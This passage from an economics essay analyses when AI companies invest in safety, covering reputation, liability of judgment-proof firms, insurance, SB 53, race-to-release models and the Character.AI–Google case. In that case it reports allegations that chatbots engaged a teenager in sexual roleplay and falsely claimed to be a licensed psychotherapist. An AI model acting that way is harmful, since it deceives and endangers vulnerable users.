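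AI companies also replace their models every few months. If quality becomes obsolete very quickly, customers can infer little about the next model from the last one, so they rely on what they expect of the company. No firm then invests in quality if customers learn from successes, but firms with good reputations can still find it worthwhile if customers learn from failures, because customers expect care from them and would stop expecting it after a breakdown.

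Struggling entrants are a special case. In a version of their model where a firm must close once its reputation falls too low, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that a firm close to that point can stop investing because it does not expect to survive long enough to benefit. They later find that a firm near closure has much less incentive to invest if it does not know its own quality. AI developers often do not know how safe their models are, so a start-up that is running out of money may have little reason to find out.

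### Customers who cannot leave

*R* is large only if customers would leave after a failure. An office whose documents, staff training and other software all depend on one supplier may stay anyway. If locked-in customers reduced the incumbent's *R* from 300 to 50, the highest risk it accepted would rise from 5% to 20/150, or about 13%.

In Rasmusen's model, a monopolist has less to lose by cheating than a competitive firm does. Suppose a careless version of the product costs 6 to make and customers would knowingly pay up to 8 for it. A competitive firm that cheats loses all its customers, so a price of 10.20 is enough to keep it honest. A monopolist that cheats can still sell the careless version at 8, because its customers have no other supplier, so it stays honest only if it can charge 12.20. But a monopolist can also charge more, and Rasmusen proves that careful production is possible under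 monopoly whenever it is possible under competition. The proof assumes that the monopolist can charge each customer the full value of the careful product, which would be difficult for a company that gives its chatbot away.

Lock-in also reduces the pressure on an incumbent to hurry, since an entrant cannot take customers who cannot leave. It is worse for safety if customers would leave for a better product but not because of an accident. The incumbent's *G*, its gain from releasing now, then rises as it did when an entrant threatened its business, while *R* stays low. With *G* at 80 and *R* at 50, the incumbent would accept a risk of 80/210, or about 38%, slightly more than the 37.5% the entrant accepted when it expected the incumbent to respond to its launch.

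Even a monopolist whose customers can leave may choose the wrong amount of safety. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that such a firm considers what an improvement is worth to customers on the verge of not buying, because they limit how far it can raise its price. Suppose extra testing costs $3 per customer and is worth $5 to the average customer, but only $1 to those on the verge. The monopolist can raise its price by only $1 without losing sales, so it skips the tests. If the values were reversed, it would pay for tests that were not worth their cost. A company would therefore invest too little in safety if its heaviest users cared most about it and the casual users on the verge of not buying hardly thought about it.

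### Harm to outsiders and shared blame

All these models assume that the person harmed is a customer or that customers care about the harm, but the victim of an AI-written fraud may not be a customer of the company that made the AI. Some customers may even prefer the less safe product because it refuses fewer requests. Harm to non-customers reduces *R* only if it frightens or disgusts enough paying customers, so a company that sells to cautious hospitals and banks has more to lose from the same accident than one whose customers want few restrictions.

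Customers may also blame the wrong company. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, one firm's bad quality reduces every firm's future sales. Suppose an AI accident would destroy 300 of future profit, but the loss falls equally on six AI companies because the public blames the industry in general. The company at fault loses 50, and if it is the incumbent in the example, it will again accept a risk of about 13%. The other five lose 250 between them. Large companies have the most to lose from other firms' accidents, which gives them a reason to support common safety rules.

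Shared blame can also persist. In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation, people see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by the group. If the group has behaved badly, a member gains little by behaving well, and new members can suffer for the conduct of members who left long ago. A careful AI start-up that enters the market after a scandal might find that no customer will pay for its care, and so have less reason to stay careful.

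### Safety as a selling point

An entrant can also make safety the reason to choose its product, as Anthropic has tried to do. This lets the entrant avoid competing with larger companies on price alone. Customers who chose the company because they trust it would be the first to leave after a failure. Suppose this raises the entrant's *R* from 40 to 190, while its gain from release stays at 50 and its damages at 10. The highest risk it accepts then falls from 50% to 20% (50/250).

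Customers will pay for safety if they bear the cost of failures and can tell safe products from unsafe ones. A bank that would have to compensate its clients for a chatbot's mistakes meets the first condition more clearly than someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages. The second condition is harder to meet because a new firm has no record, and Shapiro's entrant has to sell at a loss until it acquires one. Minimum standards can help. If the law in the earlier example banned any version that cost less than 8 to make, a firm could save only 2 by cutting quality. The lowest price at which it would maintain quality would drop from 10.20 to 10.10, and an entrant would lose 2 per customer in its first year instead of 4. But customers who did not care about quality would have to pay more for the cheapest product.

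Many AI developers sell their models to other businesses, which build products for the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a supply chain, with one developer and several competing firms that use its model. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and a chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains over the fee, decides whether to add its own training, and competes for customers.

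Tsoy finds that competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. A safer chatbot reduces an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, and the agency ignores the others' loss. With four agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that agencies that do their own training make their models about 41% safer, measured by effective training data, than would maximize the industry's combined profits. This is still about 6% below the level that would be best for the agencies, the developer and the buyers together, even before counting the harm accidents do to buyers. But more competitors can reduce each agency's profits so much that it invests less.

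The developer may invest too little in safety training. The training benefits every agency, but the developer bargains with each separately and receives only part of what the training is worth to them. The agencies would jointly gain by paying for more, yet no single agency has enough reason to do so. The shortfall is larger when the developer charges by usage than when it charges a flat subscription. In the main model, the developer loses no reputation when a chatbot misbehaves, because customers blame the agency. An extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results.

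In such a market, a company that sells AI to competing businesses has some reason to care about safety even if the public has never heard of the company. However, Tsoy does not compare incumbents with entrants, and the model includes only one developer, so it cannot show whether a newcomer could win business by offering safer AI. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as developers add safety data.

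## Who pays when a released system causes harm

After a serious failure, a company can lose customers and also have to pay damages. In the worked example, the victims claim 80 from whichever firm caused the harm. The incumbent can pay all of it, but the entrant has only 10, so *A* is 80 for the incumbent and 10 for the entrant. This difference comes from the firms' assets, not from profits on an older product. OpenAI, for example, is an entrant but could pay far larger claims than a new start-up.

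### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything. Such a person may take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile, and may take too little care in carrying them out. Similarly, a judgment-proof AI developer may release a system that it should have held back, and may skip tests that it should have run.

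In Shavell's model, taking care requires effort but makes an accident less likely. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A firm with very few assets takes no care, and above a certain level of assets, care increases with assets. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. The poorest firms behave as they do under strict liability, but a firm starts to take proper care while its assets are still smaller than the harm it could cause. This is because proper care frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes a claim less likely.

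The tests described earlier cut the chance of failure from 10% to 4%. Under strict liability, they are worth 6 to the entrant, and would be worth 10.2 if it could pay the full claim of 80. Under a negligence rule that excuses any firm that ran the tests, these values rise to 6.4 and 13.4. The negligence rule therefore adds little incentive to test for a firm that has little to lose in court. It also requires a court to decide how much testing is enough, and for AI there is no settled answer.

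### What insurance would change

Insurance could make the entrant pay for the whole risk in advance. Suppose an insurer covers the full claim and charges a premium equal to the average payout, 80*p*. The entrant pays this premium whether or not the system fails, so it releases the system if

(1 − *p*) × 50 > 40*p* + 80*p*,

which gives a threshold of 50/170, or about 29%. Insurance closes a little under half of the gap between the entrant's 50% and the incumbent's 5%. The rest of the gap remains because the entrant still gains more from a release and has less reputation to lose.

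The entrant would not buy this insurance voluntarily. The premium is 8 at a 10% chance of failure, but an uninsured entrant expects to pay only 1 in damages. Shavell proved that a firm that cares only about its average return never insures against harm greater than its assets. A firm that dislikes risk buys insurance only if its assets are above a critical level.

A law could make insurance compulsory, but the effect on safety would depend on what insurers can observe. If the premium falls when the entrant runs the tests, the tests are worth 10.2 to it. If the insurer can't tell who has tested and charges everyone a premium of 8, the tests are worth only 5.4. That is less than with no insurance, because the insurer now pays the damages. Insurers would have trouble judging AI developers, who often do not know how safe their own models are.

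### Harm that no company could pay for

Suppose a catastrophe leads to claims of 100,000, and the incumbent has assets of 1,000. When the claim was 80, the incumbent paid all of it and the entrant paid an eighth. Now the incumbent pays 1% and the entrant 0.01%, so both firms can ignore nearly all the harm. The incumbent is still more careful than the entrant. Because it would lose 1,000 instead of 80, its threshold falls from 5% to 20/1,320, or about 1.5%. But if it had to pay for all the harm, its threshold would be about 0.02%, so it accepts about 75 times too much risk.

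*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a similar example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball valued the company at $800 billion. Anthropic has become more valuable since, but it still could not pay such a claim. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to prevent catastrophes if prevention costs them money now.

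Baker considers this too pessimistic. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society. Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt once claims reached $400 billion, since much of its value is goodwill. Prevention is then worth $40 million to the company, or 8% of what it is worth to society. But the company would spend more than 8% of the best amount on safety, because the first precautions usually reduce risk the most. In Baker's model it spends $13.3 million, which is 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. The shortfall still leaves society with more than $100 million of expected damage instead of $8.7 million. The result depends on Baker's assumption that each extra dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, and nobody knows whether safety research works that way.

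### What banks had to lose

Economists have studied a similar problem in banking. The American government insures bank deposits, and for decades it charged every bank the same rate, however risky the bank's loans were. A bank that made risky loans kept the profits if they succeeded, while the insurer repaid the depositors if the bank failed. Even so, the system ran fairly smoothly for most of 50 years, until major problems appeared in the early 1980s.

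In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that valuable charters had discouraged banks from taking risks. A charter is a licence to operate, and it was worth a great deal when few competitors could enter a bank's market. A bank that failed lost its charter and the future profits that came with it. As competition reduced the value of charters, banks had less to lose, so they made riskier investments and held less capital to absorb losses. In the working-paper version (1988), Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital.

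*R* in the release condition is like the value of a bank's charter, and the victims who go unpaid are like the deposit insurer. In the earlier example, an entrant's launch of a competing product raised the incumbent's threshold from 5% to about 12%, with *R* held at 300. If competition also cuts *R* to 100, the threshold becomes 50/230, or about 22%, so a profitable incumbent may be careful only while its market stays profitable.

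*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) disputed the general claim that competition makes banks riskier. It reviewed the evidence, called it "mixed", and described how competition could make banks safer. A bank with few competitors charges more interest on its loans, and borrowers who owe more interest choose riskier projects, so more of them default. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) replied that higher interest rates also bring the bank more income from borrowers who repay, which helps cover its losses. In a model with both effects, more competition usually makes banks safer when the market has very few of them, and riskier once it has more.

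Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism is harder to apply to AI than Keeley's, which requires only that a failure would cost the company its future profits. Boyd and de Nicoló's depends on customers taking more risk when they pay more. Something similar could happen in AI if a dominant developer charged so much for its model that the businesses building on it spent less on their own safety work.

### Letting a smaller firm take the risk

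An incumbent that will not release a risky system can still profit if a smaller firm releases one. It can invest in the smaller firm, license the technology, or hire the people who built it once the product has succeeded.

In the worked example, the incumbent expects to lose 20 overall if it releases a system with a 10% chance of failure. If it instead pays 10 for half of a start-up's gain from releasing such a system, it receives 25 if the system works and nothing if it fails. It pays the 10 either way, so its expected profit is 0.9 × 25 − 10 = 12.5. If the system fails, the victims claim 80, but the start-up pays them only 10.

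Shavell suggested extending liability to anyone who has assets and can control what the smaller firm does. If a court made the incumbent pay the missing 70, its expected profit would fall by 7, to 5.5, but the investment would still be worth making. If customers also blamed the incumbent, and it lost the 240 of future profit that depends on its older products, its expected profit would fall by another 24, and it would do better not to invest. In this example, the incumbent's distance from the product protects it more from damage to its brand than from liability.

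Companies in hazardous industries may have used small firms to shift risk away from themselves, as the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in 1990. But partnering with a small firm does not always protect the large one. When Microsoft put OpenAI's model into its search engine, it exposed its own reputation and assets to the model's failures.

### Character.AI and Google

The best-documented AI case began with Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two Google engineers who worked on a conversational language model called LaMDA. Much of the public account comes from an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The order repeats the plaintiff's allegations, which a judge must treat as true when deciding whether a case may proceed.

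According to those allegations, the two engineers asked to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Google encouraged the engineers to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left that November and founded Character Technologies. About a year later the company launched Character.AI, where people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities.

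Google became involved with Character.AI again in May 2023, when it agreed to supply cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model. Google also rehired both founders, along with several important employees. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Shazeer became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models.

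*Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals in the preceding months and that regulators were already examining them. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that the US Justice Department had begun examining whether Google structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid a formal merger review.

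Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, she said chatbots engaged her son in sexual roleplay, falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist and never directed him to a person who could help. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Other families later brought similar cases.

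The defendants asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case, but in May 2025 the judge let all but one of her claims proceed, as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge accepted two ways Google might be liable. Google might have supplied a defective component, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the model behind the app. It might also have knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product, because its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA and its cloud service was essential to the app. Google told Law360 that the companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed the app or any part of it.

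Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that the judge could not consider what either company had done about the dangers after 2021. That evidence could have changed this ruling. If Google had believed that somebody had fixed the problem, it might not have had the knowledge that the second claim required.

No court decided the question. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

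Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits, and the attention of regulators. Kentucky had already sued the company and its founders. Other states had tried to negotiate safety terms but "could not reach agreement" before the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In late 2025, the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse this.

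In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to auction Character.AI's platform and its users' private chats. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered by minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The bankruptcy fits Shavell's theory only loosely, because lawsuits were just one of its causes. The company also had significant revenue struggles (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Because the settlement is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid. If Google paid most of the money, its distance from the product did not fully protect it, and the families got more than they could have from the start-up alone.

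### Motive and inference

Shazeer's public remarks make the founders' motive fairly clear. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so the two decided to found a start-up and "maximally accelerate". Garcia's testimony quotes another interview, in which Shazeer said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks support the idea that a valuable brand makes an incumbent cautious, because they come from someone who wanted to release the product and saw brand risk as the obstacle.

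Google's motive is much less clear. Garcia alleged that the founders created the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company" behind. But her complaint also says that Google urged them to stay, which would be odd if it wanted them to take the risk elsewhere. Google could have made the 2024 deal simply to recover two valuable researchers. Google had no licence when Setzer died, although it was already supplying computing power and held the note. None of the public evidence shows that Google planned to pass the risk to a smaller firm.

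Risk can also move from an incumbent to a start-up without anyone planning it. Google refused to release a chatbot, the people who most wanted to release one left to found Character.AI, and Google later acquired rights to their technology. If this happens often, start-ups will be more willing to take risks, partly because their founders left incumbents they found too cautious. The case is an imperfect comparison of an incumbent with an entrant, because Google's LaMDA was a general conversational model, whereas Character.AI offered companions and romantic characters to users as young as 12. Google might also have released LaMDA with restrictions that would have made it much safer.

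### Laws that exempt smaller developers

Several AI laws impose their main duties only on large developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation only from this group. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

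SB 53's fines add little to *A*, even for the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the stricter rules. The duty to publish a framework could matter more, because if a company broke its own published rules, victims might persuade a court that it was negligent.

Exempting a judgment-proof entrant from fines does not change *A*. If the entrant already owes 80 and has only 10, it cannot pay a further fine of 20, so its threshold stays at 50%. Exempting it from duties that apply before a release matters much more, because a required test reduces *p* whether or not the firm could pay damages. Shavell recommended direct safety regulation for this reason, but warned that the regulator's knowledge limits how well it works.

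The argument for exempting small developers is that paperwork and tests cost every company about the same, so they burden entrants more. Models trained with little computing power are also less likely to cause a catastrophe, although this becomes less true as developers learn to train capable models with less. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than computing power, because a start-up with rich investors can train a powerful model before it has many sales. An exemption based on revenue also favours the firms least deterred by the threat of paying damages.

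SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so an incumbent can't escape the stricter rules by moving a model into a subsidiary. A start-up does not become an affiliate just because a large company licenses its technology or lends it money, as Google did with Character.AI. In any case, SB 53's safety framework deals with catastrophes, not harms like those Garcia alleged.

A law could instead raise *A* directly by requiring developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both rules can reduce risk but may also exclude firms that should operate. An asset requirement of 80 would keep the entrant out of the market even if its system had only a 1% chance of failure, while insurance for that system would cost the entrant only 0.8.

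## Why firms release early, and why some wait for a rival to go first

So far, differences in profits, reputation and assets have explained why the incumbent and the entrant make different decisions. Competition can also change the decisions of two identical firms. Each may release a system that it would have tested first if it had no rival, or hold back in the hope that the other will release first and discover the dangers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analysed both outcomes in a single model in *AI Safety and Competition*. Neither firm in the model has an older product to protect, so there is no replacement effect.

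### One firm alone

The model has two periods. A firm can release its system in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second. For a firm without a rival, four quantities matter:

- *λ* is the prior risk, the probability before any testing that the system is unsafe. In this model an unsafe system always fails as soon as the firm releases it, so *λ* is the same as *p* in the release condition.
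- *L* is what the firm loses in a failure, as a multiple of the profit a safe system would earn in one period without competition. Choi and colleagues call it liability, but lost future profit has the same effect, so *L* corresponds to (*R* + *A*)/*G*.
- *β* is the accuracy of testing, the chance that the tests expose an unsafe system. They never condemn a safe one.
- *δ* is the weight of the second period's profits relative to the first's.

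If there were only one period and no tests, the firm would release its system when 1 − *λ* > *λL*, or *λ* < 1/(1 + *L*), which is the same release condition as before. In the earlier example, *L* is 19 for the incumbent and 1 for the entrant. A firm with an *L* of 4 is between them, with a threshold of 20%.

With two periods, a release also shows whether the system is safe. If it fails, the firm withdraws it and avoids a second loss. Releasing at once is therefore worth

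(1 − *λ*)(1 + *δ*) − *λL*,

while testing first is worth

*δ*[(1 − *λ*) − *λ*(1 − *β*)*L*].

When *L* = 4, *δ* = 1, *β* = 0.8 and the prior risk is 22%, releasing at once is worth 0.78 × 2 − 0.88 = 0.68, and testing first is worth 0.78 − 0.176 = 0.604. The firm releases at once even though it expects to lose 0.10 in the first period, because real use will reveal a danger that the tests might miss. The two options are worth the same at a risk of 1/4.2, or about 24%. Between that level and 1/1.8, or about 56%, the firm tests first. At higher risks it never releases the system, even after a clean test.

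If the tests caught fewer than half of unsafe systems, the firm would not use them. It would release at once whenever the risk was below 33% and otherwise abandon the system. Poor tests can therefore make a firm release sooner, because it has little to gain by waiting for the results.

Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would not release at the best time for society, because customers gain more from a safe system than they pay for it. Choi and colleagues show that the right liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the customers' extra benefit, both measured in the same units as *L*. If *C* equals the firm's profit of 1, the firm should pay for half the harm. For a catastrophe that did harm of 100, the right liability would be 50, far more than the 4 in this example.

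### The gain from moving first

With a rival, the model has two more quantities. The first is *ρ*, the correlation between the two firms' risks, which is 0 if the safety of each system is independent of the other's and 1 if the systems are always both safe or both unsafe. The second is *k*, the share of the market that a firm keeps if it releases a safe system in the first period and its rival enters in the second. This share is more than half, and the excess over half is the first-mover advantage. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally, so each gets half the profit from a safe system or half the loss from an unsafe one.

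Suppose that the tests are perfect, with *λ* = 0.21, *L* = 4, *ρ* = 0.5, *k* = 0.7 and *δ* = 1. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to earn 0.79 − 0.84, a loss of 0.05. Since testing would have told it just as much, a firm without a rival would wait. But both systems are safe with probability

(1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*) = 0.624 + 0.083 = 0.707,

and the first mover then gets 70% of the later market instead of 50%. Moving first is worth 0.2 × 0.707, or about 0.14, which is more than the expected loss of 0.05. The table shows what a firm earns in each case.

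| | Rival releases at once | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases at once | 0.411 | 0.528 |
| Firm tests first | 0.295 | 0.436 |

Each firm earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. So both do, and earn 0.411, although they would have earned 0.436 if both had tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and prove that with perfect tests it happens whenever the gain from moving first exceeds the first period's expected loss. The race reduces the firms' profits by only about 6%, but the chance that at least one unsafe system reaches the public rises from zero to 29%.

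Only a narrow range of risks produces this race. With perfect tests, a firm without a rival releases at once only if the risk is below 20%. Competition raises that limit to about 23% in this example, or to 26% if the first mover keeps the whole market. The effect is larger when an early lead lasts much longer than the tests would take. If the second period counted five times as much as the first, the limit would be about 32% even with *k* at 0.7.

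Other models also predict that firms will race at an expected loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. If the market is larger than a critical size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A firm may also move first because it thinks its rival is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this motive the "saviour premium". The premium equals the firm's loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two firms' chances of being safe, as the firm judges them. If a firm would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%, moving first is worth an extra 0.5. If each firm believes it is the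 safer one, both have this extra reason to hurry.

### Fear of missing out

When the first-mover advantage is smaller, a firm may release early only because it expects its rival to do the same. Suppose *k* is 0.55 instead of 0.7. If its rival tests first, a firm earns 0.422 by releasing at once and 0.436 by testing, so it tests. If its rival releases at once, the firm earns 0.411 by also releasing at once and 0.401 by testing, so it releases. Both firms may therefore keep testing, or both may keep releasing early, because neither gains by switching alone. Choi and colleagues call the early releases a race driven by "fear of missing out". In this example, such a race is possible when *k* is between about 0.535 and 0.571.

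A credible promise to wait would be enough to prevent this kind of race, because neither firm would gain by breaking it. With *k* at 0.7, however, a firm that broke the promise would earn 0.528 instead of 0.436, so the agreement would need enforcement. Antitrust law may also discourage such agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of US antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from joint safety testing and other cooperation, even when it is clearly beneficial.

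Both kinds of race depend on the assumption that a failure costs a firm half as much when it shares the market. This is reasonable for everyday harms, which increase with the number of users, but less so for a catastrophe, which might need only one malicious user. If a failure in the original example cost a firm 4 however many customers it had, two firms that released early together would each lose about 0.01. A firm whose rival had released early would do better to test first and earn 0.295, so one firm would still release early but the other would wait.

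### Letting the rival find out

Firms can also release too late for their own good, because the first to release bears the whole risk of a failure, while its rival can learn the result without releasing its own system. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe (*ρ* = 1), the tests catch 75% of unsafe systems, and the prior risk is 29%, with *L*, *k* and *δ* as before. If its rival releases at once, a firm earns 0.130 by also releasing and 0.213 by waiting for the result. If its rival waits, the firm earns 0.047 by releasing alone and 0.101 by waiting. Both firms therefore wait and earn 0.101 each, although they would each have earned 0.130 if both had released.

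Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only in terms of the firms' profits. Releasing immediately would carry a 29% chance of exposing the public to an unsafe system. If both firms wait and test, the chance that an unsafe system gets past at least one firm's tests is about 13%. Choi and colleagues also find that society does best if neither firm releases in the first period, provided a failure would do enough harm and the two periods count about equally.

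Waiting for a rival's results makes sense only if they are more informative than the firm's own tests. Suppose a firm puts the prior risk that its system is unsafe at 21%, and its tests catch 90% of unsafe systems. A clean test reduces the estimated risk to 2.6%. If its rival's system then fails and *ρ* is 0.5, the estimate rises to 13%, which is below the 20% the firm will accept, so it releases anyway. If *ρ* is 0.8, the estimate rises to 35% and the firm holds its system back.

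A firm may also wait even if it learns nothing from its rival's results. When failure is likely and the first-mover advantage is small, a rival that goes first has a good chance of failing and leaving the market. The firm that waited can then have all the customers.

In the model, each firm keeps its test results private. If firms shared them, they could learn from each other without releasing anything, but the benefits are uncertain. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, studied firms that compete to be the first to invest in the same risky project. When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, how much they disclose doesn't affect welfare, because the race uses up all the profit anyway. When some firms disclose more than others, a policy that pushes all of them to disclose more can backfire.

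### What tips the balance

Accurate tests can turn one problem into the other. The next table shows which levels of prior risk lead to each outcome, with *ρ* kept at 1, *L* at 4, *k* at 0.7 and *δ* at 1.

| Outcome | Tests catch 75% | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms release at once | Below 26% | Below 25% |
| One releases and the other waits | 26–28% | Never |
| Both release or both wait, depending on what they expect | Never | 25–26% |
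| Both wait | Above 28% | Above 26% |
| Both would earn most if neither released at once | Above 31% | Above 24% |

With the weaker tests, the firms wait when they would earn more by releasing (between 28% and 31%), but with the better tests they release when they would earn more by waiting (between 24% and 25%, and possibly up to 26%). Better tests make waiting more profitable for the firms jointly, but each still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues find that in most cases, as tests become more accurate, each problem becomes more likely and then less likely, or the reverse.

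In the general analysis, *L* and *δ* are both 1, and a single-period release would be unprofitable above a 50% risk. As the risk rises, firms first race to release, then wait too long. Above a risk of about 73%, neither firm releases early, which also maximizes their joint profits. A larger first-mover advantage makes races more likely, but only when the risk is below two thirds.

Correlation between the firms' risks worsens whichever problem already exists, racing or waiting, with some exceptions. It encourages races because a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a rival that also has one. In the example with perfect tests, the gain from moving first rises from 0.12 when the risks are independent to 0.16 when they are perfectly correlated. Correlation also encourages waiting, because a rival's release then reveals more about a firm's own system.

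These results assume that competition divides the market without lowering prices. In an extension, a price war reduces each firm's profit from releasing early, but it reduces the two firms' joint profit from early release even more. Firms are therefore forced to race under a wider range of conditions, at least in the cases that Choi and colleagues examined.

### How alike AI systems are, and how loyal their users

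Systems from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some of the models' training data may have included answers.

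These figures suggest that an AI company should take a rival's accident as a warning about its own system. They are not estimates of *ρ*, because they cover wrong answers and *ρ* concerns serious failures. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also shows that conclusions about similarity can change drastically with the models and questions compared, and with how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

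The evidence on *k* is mixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people, probably more interested in technology than most, and found that 82% had used at least two AI assistants in the past six months. People who already use several assistants can easily move to a better one, which weakens the first-mover advantage. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found similar behaviour among applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, and developers there adopted improved models within weeks. Yet Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test, though Google had limited how much developers could use Gemini.

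*State of AI* (2026), which also used OpenRouter's data, offers an explanation. Most users soon leave a model, but those who adopt it when it first solves a problem they care about often stay. About 40% of the users who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a much larger share than in later groups. These early users may have built their software around the model by then. The advantage therefore goes to the first model that does a particular task well enough, so a company gains little by rushing out a model that can't yet do it.

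### A late start with many customers

A firm that already has many customers for an older product may be able to launch second and still catch up. Suppose it could take half the market after launching second, and the other numbers are the same as in the first race. If its rival releases at once, this firm earns 0.436 by testing first and 0.411 by releasing at once, so it waits. Its rival would also lose the reward for going first, because releasing alone would earn it only 0.386 instead of 0.436. In this model, an incumbent's ability to catch up makes both firms more willing to wait.

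The rival may go first anyway if it has less to lose. With an *L* of 1 and a risk of 21%, an entrant expects to earn 0.58 from releasing alone in the first period, so it doesn't need a first-mover advantage. The incumbent can then watch the entrant's release and learn from any failure. Choi and colleagues assume identical firms, so their model doesn't cover how such differences affect a race.

Google's Gemini shows that a later product can win many users, but also that the earlier one can keep more of them. In 2026, ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). At the end of May it was 46.4%, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by IT之家 (2026, *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%*). ChatGPT had 63% of the combined share of ChatGPT and Gemini.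 A *k* of 0.63 would still be high enough to cause a race in the example with perfect tests. But ChatGPT's share was falling, and its lead may not come entirely from having been first.

### When a firm cannot take its product back

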